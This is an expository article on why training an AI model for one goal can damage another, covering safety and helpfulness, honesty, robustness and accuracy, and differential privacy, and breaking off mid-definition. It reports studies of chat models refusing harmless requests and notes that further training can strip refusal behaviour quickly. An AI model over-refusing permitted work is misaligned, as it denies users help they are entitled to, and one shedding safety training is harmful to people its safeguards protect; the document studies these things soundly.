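# One-Directional Tradeoffs in Aligning AI Models: Why Training for One Goal Can Damage Another While the Reverse Does Not

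## What it means for a tradeoff to run in one direction

Training an AI model for one goal often changes how well it does on another. Training for goal A can harm performance on goal B even though training for B barely affects performance on A. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on preferences about coherence and on preferences about verbosity. Coherence training lowered the model's verbosity score by 0.363, while verbosity training changed its coherence score by only 0.005.

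The effect in this case is modest. On a second measure, the share of test pairs on which the model shifted toward the preferred answer, verbosity fell by 4.7 percentage points and coherence rose by 1.2. With roughly 400 to 530 test pairs and a single random seed, an error of two points either way is ordinary. But researchers have reported the same one-directional pattern for safety and helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, robustness and accuracy, and privacy and utility. Developers usually train for such goals in stages, so the direction of the damage matters when deciding which stage should come first.

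### The goals and the training methods

Helpfulness is how well a model does what the user asks. Harmlessness is how reliably it avoids causing or assisting harm. Studies of chat models usually measure harmlessness by how often the model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained for harmlessness alone refused most prompts, and had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score in the comparison. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

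Honesty means that a model says what it represents as true, whereas truthfulness means that what it says is true. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, measured both before and after training the model Qwen3-8B further on ordinary chat conversations. Its honesty score, from a test that compares the model's answers with and without pressure, rose from 0.31 to 0.63. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods, fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

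Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an adversary has changed slightly to cause errors. Privacy here mostly means differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the distribution of the trained model. Its usual counterpart is utility, or how well the model still does its task.

Three training methods recur. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example responses for it to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model that gives the preferred response the higher score, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For each pair it computes

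h = log [p(preferred) / p(rejected)] − log [q(preferred) / q(rejected)]

where p is the probability under the model in training and q the probability under a frozen reference model. The loss is −log σ(βh), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks as h grows. A lower β lets the model drift further from the reference. The product βh is the preference margin, the score in the coherence and verbosity example. Zero means no change from the reference, and a positive value means that the model now favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference does.

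In a second stage of DPO, the reference is usually the model produced by the first stage. Bhandari and colleagues followed that practice in training but measured every margin against the original model, which keeps the scores comparable across stages. They also trained only a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total, using a common resource-saving method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

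### The cross-effect

A cross-effect is the change in a model's score on goal B when developers train it only for goal A. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) defines the same idea for risks. It scores a model on several risks before and after applying a defence against one of them, then subtracts the first scores from the second. Any change in the other risks is a cross-effect. For two goals, the results fit in a two-by-two table. The scores here are invented, out of 100, and the starting model scores 60 on both goals.

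| | Measured on A | Measured on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for A only | 80 (+20) | 45 (−15) |
| Trained for B only | 59 (−1) | 80 (+20) |

Training for A lowers B by 15, while training for B lowers A by only 1, so the tradeoff runs from A to B. The gains on the diagonal also matter because they show how much each kind of training improved its own goal. These gains are equal in the invented table, but in the coherence and verbosity example, coherence training raised its own margin by 0.925 and verbosity training raised its own by 4.048. Verbosity training still damaged coherence less than coherence training damaged verbosity, so a difference in training strength cannot explain the result.

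The sign of a measured effect can depend on the test. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) compares reward models trained only for helpfulness with models trained only for harmlessness, using several tests of helpfulness. On easy pairs from AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary instruction following, the helpfulness-trained models picked the better response 87.4% of the time and the harmlessness-trained models 17.8%. On one set of pairs built to catch answers that only look helpful, the helpfulness-trained models scored 23.5% and the harmlessness-trained models 74.3%. These results don't measure cross-effects, because they include no score for a common starting point, but they show that a claim like "harmlessness training hurts helpfulness" needs to specify the test.

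### Four claims that sound alike

People who call a tradeoff asymmetric may mean that, from the same starting model, training for one goal affects a second goal more than training for the second affects the first. Comparisons often lack this shared starting model, which is essential. Meng and colleagues report that defences against bias worsen privacy, while privacy defences leave fairness unchanged or improve it. In their broad survey, however, the two kinds of defence began from different models, and three of the five privacy defences significantly raised agreement with stereotypes, by 12 to 14% of the starting score. Their follow-up is better evidence because it applied both kinds of defence to the same two small models and found the asymmetry there.

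Others mean that training for A survives later training for B, while training for B does not survive later training for A. The measure for this is persistence, which Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, introduced in an experiment on tool-using agents. With every score taken on goal A,

persistence of A = (score after A then B − score after B alone) / (score after A alone − score after B alone)

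A value of 0 means the second stage erased everything the first stage had gained over training for B alone, and a value of 1 means it erased none of that gain. The value can exceed 1 if the second stage improves the first goal further, or fall below 0 if it pushes the first goal below the level that training for B alone would give. In the invented example, suppose training for A and then B leaves A at 75. The persistence of A is then (75 − 59) / (80 − 59), or 0.76. If training for B and then A leaves B at 50, the persistence of B is (50 − 45) / (80 − 45), or 0.14.

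When two goals are trained in sequence, the one that persists better can be the one that training for the other goal damages. Coherence training hurt verbosity when each goal was trained separately from the original model. But the margins that Bhandari and colleagues report for sequential training give a persistence of 0.94 for verbosity and 0.78 for coherence. Anyone who inferred a training order from the cross-effects alone would have expected coherence to persist better.

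A different kind of claim compares the effects of increasing and decreasing a single trait. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to answer more warmly, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. They then fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so coldness had little effect on the whole, although a 13-point improvement is substantial. Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth caused the errors in the warm models. Even if it did, the experiment did not include training a model for accuracy and then measuring its warmth, so it cannot show whether accuracy training affects warmth.

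Finally, a behaviour may be harder to train into a model than to train out of it. Ji and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), found that training a model away from aligned behaviour ran at a consistently lower loss than training it toward that behaviour. This asymmetry doesn't require a second goal, since a model can lose its refusals quickly under further training even if refusal training never made it less helpful. A lost behaviour also leaves traces in the model. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on one dataset and then reversed the training until the behaviour score returned to its starting value. In one run, the average log-probability per token on the first dataset was −2.874 after 1,024 steps of original training, against −3.000 with none, and models with more of that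 training relearned the behaviour faster.

### Why a strict tradeoff runs both ways

The Pareto front is the set of achievable models in which neither goal can improve without the other getting worse. If a model starts on the front, training that raises its score on B must lower its score on A, and vice versa. So if training raises B while A stays the same, the model did not start on the front.

In the invented table, training for B lowers the score on A by one point, where in the pure case it would not lower it at all. The argument still holds with a small extension. If each request goes to the A-trained model with probability 1/21 and to the B-trained model otherwise, the average score is 60 on A, the same as the starting model's, and about 78 on B. This mixture of two existing models beats the starting model by about 18 points on B without lowering the score on A, so the starting model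 was well inside the front.

For small moves along a smooth Pareto front, the rates at which two goals trade off are reciprocals. If gaining a point on A means losing a tenth of a point on B, then gaining a point on B means losing ten points on A. A steep front therefore does not make a tradeoff one-way, since the loss per point gained is small in one direction only because it is large in the other.

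A real one-directional case therefore needs another condition, and the simplest is a starting model that is off the front. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives good evidence that this happens. It compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to comply or refuse depending on the request. The other received a reward equal to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a blunt refusal received little reward. Human reviewers rated the second model about as safe (0.90 against 0.87) and judged it more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the refusal-trained model. Automated graders did find a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illicit acts. Overall, though, much of the helpfulness lost through refusal training did not make the model safer.

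A tradeoff can also appear to run in one direction because a score is already at its floor or ceiling. For example, helpfulness training cannot lower the harmlessness of a model that already complies with every harmful request. The cross-effect is then zero regardless of how the two goals relate.

The training method may also fail to follow the front. When a model starts on the front, improving one goal must worsen the other, but one method may lower the other goal by one point and another by fifteen, because the second method ends up inside the front. Plaut found that training for safety and helpfulness together only moved the model to another point on the same downward line as the other runs, although the data contained examples that were both safe and helpful. The joint runs had fewer training pairs, which may be part of the reason. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling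 via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), sequential training lowered the helpfulness win rate to between 34% and 46%, below the 50% baseline, while simultaneous training reached 53 to 54%. Unless the sequential runs gained extra safety in return, the training schedule caused the loss.

### How units, floors and ceilings imitate an asymmetry

Equal damage can look unequal when it is measured in percentages. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates the problem with memory: two effects that add on a scale of memory strength appear to interact when a curve converts strength into the probability of recall. The same thing happens with test scores. Suppose training for each of two goals lowers the score on the other goal by one unit on a logistic (log-odds) scale. A score of 99% falls to 97.3%, and a score of 50% falls to 26.9%. The cross-effects are −1.7 and −23.1 percentage points, and they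 differ only because the two scores started at different levels.

A ceiling on scores can inflate a published effect. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that larger models depend less on how much training text a language has when they solve maths problems. The estimated interaction was −0.265 in the full data and −0.188 after excluding every model that scored 90% or more in English, so the ceiling accounted for between a quarter and a third of the estimate but not the rest.

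A measure's floor, the score it gives by chance, can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines how far the action sequences of tool-using agents stay the same when the language of the task changes. Unrelated sequences agreed at about 0.56 by chance, and at up to 0.95 when they were short. Correcting for this chance agreement reversed which of two smaller models appeared to retain more of its action sequence across languages.

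Two reasonable measures can differ on whether training for one goal helped or hurt another. Bhandari and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness and then for harmlessness on a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. The harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.622 to 1.230, but it lowered accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the helpful answer more than the original model did, from 67.3% to 57.4%. Accuracy is the better guide to how widespread the change was, because large gains on some pairs can raise an average even when most pairs get worse.

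Relative changes can also distort comparisons, because the same absolute change looks larger when the starting score is low. Meng and colleagues divide each change by the starting score, so a rise in risk from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 100%, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as 2%. The 7.43-point rise in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found corresponds to an average relative increase of 59.7%, with the largest relative increases on the tasks where the original models made the fewest errors.

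A claim of asymmetry is stronger if it holds on more than one scale. The asymmetry between coherence and verbosity does, at least partly. In raw margins, one cross-effect is about 70 times the other. As a share of the gain from training directly on the damaged goal, the loss is 9% for verbosity and 0.5% for coherence, a ratio of about 17.

### Three explanations

On one view, the asymmetry comes from the goals themselves. Any model may have to lose some accuracy to become more robust or private, without having to lose robustness or privacy to become more accurate. If so, better training could reduce the avoidable part of the accuracy loss but never eliminate the loss entirely.

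On another view, the asymmetry comes from curvature and training order. If the loss for one goal rises steeply around its minimum and the loss for the other is nearly flat, the same small step damages the first goal far more than the second. The order of steps also matters, because swapping two small steps can change where the model ends up. The Lie bracket gives this difference to leading order.

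The remaining view attributes the asymmetry to how strongly the training data teach each goal. A strong, consistent signal changes a model more, and more durably, than a weak or noisy one, so different data for the same two goals could shrink or reverse the asymmetry.

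## The view that the goals make unequal demands: robustness and accuracy

Some goals require a model to ignore information that would help it meet another goal. An image classifier trained only for accuracy can use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that an adversary could reverse by changing every pixel slightly. A robust classifier cannot use those patterns. If they carry real information about the label, ignoring them lowers accuracy no matter how good the training is.

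Robustness and accuracy are a good case for examining the view that the goals themselves cause the tradeoff, because a proof supports it here and researchers have measured the tradeoff on hundreds of models. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has changed by at most ε.

### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the cost is provable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier must predict it from d + 1 numbers:

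x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, a classifier that reads only x₁ is right 95% of the time. Each of the other features is nearly useless alone because η is small, but their average predicts the label very well. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

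An adversary who can change every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 is far from able to flip x₁, which is always 1 or −1. But subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, giving the feature the distribution it would have under the opposite label. A classifier that relies on the average of the weak features is then wrong about 99.9% of the time, while one that uses only x₁ is still 95% accurate.

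The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

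The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which x₁ and the weak features point to different labels. In clean data they disagree 5% of the time, when x₁ is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, because the adversary has reversed the weak features, so the classifier should follow x₁. The classifier cannot tell these situations apart. If it follows x₁ in a fraction q of the disagreements, its clean accuracy is about 1 − 0.05q and its robust accuracy is about 0.95q. Raising q therefore adds 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. More training data would not change this limit, because it follows from the data distribution.

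By the theorem, starting from the classifier that reads only x₁, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy from 95% to at most 19%. Training for accuracy therefore damages robustness far more here than training for robustness damages accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also prove, for a standard type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, that minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack gives 95% on both. The example is good evidence that two goals can inherently conflict, but it doesn't support a tradeoff in which robustness training harms accuracy and not the reverse.

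Real images seem to contain weak features of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. With ordinary training on only the most predictive pixels, the classifier was fairly robust, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues likewise trace the conflict to features that predict well but change under small perturbations.

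### Adversarial training and TRADES

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, and δ for the change to the input (in the theorem, δ was an error rate). For each batch of training images, an inner loop searches for the permitted change that raises the loss the most. It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back inside the limit after each step, a procedure called projected gradient descent. An outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

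This objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one with a method called TRADES. They split the robust error into two parts: the ordinary error on clean inputs, and the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change could push across its decision boundary. TRADES minimises the average of

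L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any change of output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct, and 1/λ is the price of such a change.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same network at ten values of 1/λ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between the lowest value and the highest, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The tradeoff varied widely over this range. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2.

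### Does accuracy training damage robustness?

Tsipras and colleagues report the usual loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversary who may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. These scores are now out of date, but they show the pattern that made the tradeoff well known.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 92.20% | 0.00% |
| Half ordinary, half adversarial | 84.72% | 37.56% |
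| Adversarial only | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points. Training against a weaker adversary, limited to 2 steps out of 255, lowered it by only 2.6 points, and training against a mild adversary on handwritten digits did not lower it.

The first and last rows look like a one-directional tradeoff, but the ordinary model's robust accuracy is already zero and can't fall any further. More recent models also have robust accuracy near zero. CLIP, OpenAI's widely used model for matching images with captions, averaged 0.05% in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), even though the adversary could change each colour value by only one step.

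Measuring how large a change the adversary needs avoids the floor. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) did this for 18 ordinary classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate classifiers. The paper's fitted curve shows the necessary change shrinking by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the classifiers also differed in architecture, so something other than accuracy may explain the result. Later work on ordinary models suggests the opposite relationship. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues compared 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and found that a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% lower one.

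Comparisons are more informative when they start from models that have some robustness to lose. Compared with purely adversarial training, the half-and-half mixture in the table raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4. From the most robust TRADES model to the least, clean accuracy rises by 9.6 points and robust accuracy falls by 24.1. Starting from the most robust model, the first gains in clean accuracy reduce robust accuracy less than later gains of the same size, so which goal suffers more depends on where training starts.

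A small shift of emphasis may have no consistent effect on robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained each model against adversaries of several strengths and varied the weight on clean images. Doubling a coefficient that controls this weight raised the clean accuracy of both networks tested on CIFAR-10 by less than a point. Against the strongest adversary, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points in the smaller network and fell by 1.6 in the larger.

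These comparisons all involve separately trained models, so they do not measure how training for each goal affects the other when both start from the same moderately robust model. Still, the evidence is enough to reject the simplest reading of the table, that accuracy training does not harm robustness. It appears harmless mainly because ordinary models have no robustness to lose.

### The reply from finite data

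Even if robustness and accuracy conflict in practice, the cause may be a shortage of data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that adversarial changes to images are normally too small for people to notice. People therefore show that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

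Raghunathan and colleagues show that training for robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. In a simplified version of their example, the true rule is a weighted sum of three inputs with weights (1, 0, c). One training point, (0, 0, 1), determines the third weight. The training method finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to (0, 0). Adding a second point, (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 1, changes them to (½, ½). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, predictions on clean inputs get worse on average. Extra data from adversarial training can have the same effect, even though every label is correct, because there are too few examples to determine the rest of the model.

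If this explanation is right, the loss should shrink as data grow, and on CIFAR-10 it did. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, and that the loss appeared only as the dataset grew. The two findings may be compatible. In an analysis by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues summarise, the loss from a weak adversary first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing, while the loss from an adversary strong enough to change the true label never disappears.

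Unlabelled images are a cheap source of extra data. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model on the labelled images and use it to label the others. They then train a second model adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the tradeoff for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The second model's clean error is no higher than the first's, and its robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, the method recovered part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

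| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, plus unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, plus unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images raised both the clean accuracy and the robustness of the adversarially trained model, so much of the original loss was avoidable. They also helped the ordinary model, but when both models were trained with them, the gap in clean accuracy still fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Against an adversary who rotates and shifts images, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding the unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%.

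### The reply from class separation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute the assumption that the classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the distance between images of different classes, defined as the largest difference at any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual adversary can move an image by 0.031, so it can move two images to the same point only if they are within 0.062 of each other. The classes were more than three times that far apart. Classes in the other three datasets were also far enough apart, after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

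If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of size r. Such a change leaves an input at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so no other class becomes strictly closer. This argument does not apply to the task in Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. The weak features can take any value under either label, and the adversary is strong enough to make one label's features look exactly like the other's. Zhang and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which the label alternates along a line in stripes of width ε.

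The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it. Constructing the classifier requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, whereas Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets. Separation is also a weak condition, because two different photographs nearly always differ a lot at some pixel, even when they show the same kind of object. The distances are therefore little guide to how hard the classes are to learn.

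Their experiments provide stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its own training images, but 83.5% and 43.5% on new images. The network could meet both goals at once on images it had seen but not on new ones, which fits the finite-data explanation well. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped with both goals. On a dataset of house numbers, it raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

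*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on how far robustness can move the decision boundary in two-class problems where the classifier can take any shape. As ε shrinks, the greatest distance between the boundary of the best robust classifier and that of the most accurate one shrinks at least as fast as a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is regular enough. A weak adversary can therefore force only a small shift in the boundary. The number of extra errors this shift causes depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary, and in the Tsipras task nearly all of them do.

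### Where the gap stands for image models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than the ordinary models' on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models with an exact architectural match. The larger gap is consistent with a shortage of data, since CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. Finer distinctions between classes might also depend more on fragile details.

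The best robust models have improved on both goals. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for the 2018 model of Tsipras and colleagues. The newer network is far larger, but the improvement shows that the early models were well inside the Pareto front. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5%, which is only six points higher, but the robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. Bunzel's newest robust model dates from 2024, so these figures may overstate the present gap.

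Robust models with the same clean accuracy can also differ greatly in robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested a set of robust models on 1,000 ImageNet images. Two with clean accuracy of about 75% had robust accuracy of 38.8% and 53.6%, so the less robust one could have gained a good deal of robustness without giving up accuracy.

The strongest evidence that the loss of accuracy can disappear comes from training on far more data. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP adversarially from the start, on a web-scale dataset of images and captions. It classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 60.0% of attacked ones, without training on ImageNet itself. OpenAI's original CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The two-point difference on clean images is hard to interpret because the new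 model is larger and was trained on different data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the new model scored 46.1%. That is 31 points below OpenAI's model, which scored 77.5%, but almost level with an ordinary CLIP model trained on another public dataset, which scored 46.5%, so the estimated loss from robustness depends on which model is used for comparison.

Adding robustness briefly at the end of training lowers accuracy much more. Two earlier methods fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet against an adversary of the same strength, which lowered its ImageNet-A score from 70.8% to 19.8% with one method and 23.7% with the other. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025), a basic form of adversarial fine-tuning raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 4.9% to 30.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 64.4% to 45.6%.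 The stage at which robustness was added also affected later training. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on a chat model that used CLIP to process images. The training collapsed with ordinary CLIP but made the chat model more robust when it used their robust version.

More data and earlier adversarial training removed much of the loss of accuracy that once looked inherent, so a conflict between the goals themselves explains less of it than it seemed to. The remaining gap could arise because images contain useful information that small perturbations can disrupt, as in the Tsipras task, or because the models had too little data and training. Current experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

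### Language models

For language models, the evidence is mostly about how much computation robustness requires. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested text classifiers of many sizes. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust, so greater capability alone did not ensure robustness. Under adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data for one family of these classifiers, Pythia. The computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for defence, which is slower growth than for pretraining.

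Extra computation when a model answers can also improve robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it improved performance on clean inputs but not necessarily under attack. Robustness improved substantially when earlier training had enabled the model to apply security instructions to attacked inputs.

In chat models, the nearest equivalent of the tradeoff is between answering harmless requests and resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Like the two ImageNet classifiers with equal clean accuracy, these models probably lie at different distances from the front, which would hide a tradeoff within any single model. *Addressing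 Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained to reason through unsafe interpretations of a request without letting them determine its final answer. The model refused fewer harmless requests than an earlier reasoning-based model and was more robust to attacks.

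## Privacy and utility: a guarantee that costs accuracy

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, and attackers can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in a model's training set, which is called membership inference. Differential privacy reduces both risks but lowers accuracy, mostly on rare cases. For some kinds of data, this loss is provably unavoidable, whatever the training method. Whether training for utility damages privacy is harder to settle, partly because researchers use the word "privacy" for several different things.

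### What differential privacy guarantees

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, including the record can make an outcome at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The parameter δ allows a small probability that the limit fails. It should be smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of records, because a method that publishes one record at random satisfies the definition with δ = 1/N.

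The definition limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker's test has a 1% chance of flagging a record that was not in the training data. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the test has at most a 7.4% chance of flagging the same record if it was in the data, however much the attacker knows. If ε is 8, the limit is above 100%, so it does not constrain such a test.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

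Abadi and colleagues modified ordinary gradient descent to meet this definition. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a random batch, including each record with probability q = B/N, where B is the intended batch size.
2. Compute the gradient g separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
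5. Move the weights a small distance against the result.

Clipping limits what one record can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. Choosing the clipping threshold C requires a compromise. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) explains that a high threshold requires a lot of noise, while a low one shrinks many gradients.

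Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, and an accounting method adds up the total. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training. Part of the apparent tradeoff between privacy and accuracy therefore came from loose proofs, and better mathematics removed that part without changing the model.

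With the same settings of 100,000 medical records, batches of 1,000 and C = 1, suppose one record describes a disease that appears nowhere else. Its gradient has length 20 and points in a direction no other record shares. In ordinary training, it adds 20/1,000 = 0.02 to the average gradient whenever it is in the batch. Clipping reduces this to 0.001, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.004. Over 10,000 steps, the record appears about 100 times. If its gradient stays the same, its contributions add up to 0.1, while the noise accumulates to √10,000 × 0.004 = 0.4. The model then has about a 60% chance of moving in the direction this record pushes it, compared with 50% if the record had been left out. A pattern shared by a fifth of the records can contribute up to 0.2 to the average gradient in every batch, which is 50 times the noise, so the model still learns it.

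### Why rare cases make privacy expensive

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows that this loss can be unavoidable. He defines how far a model memorises the label of a training example as

Pr[correct on the example after training with it] − Pr[correct on it after training without it]

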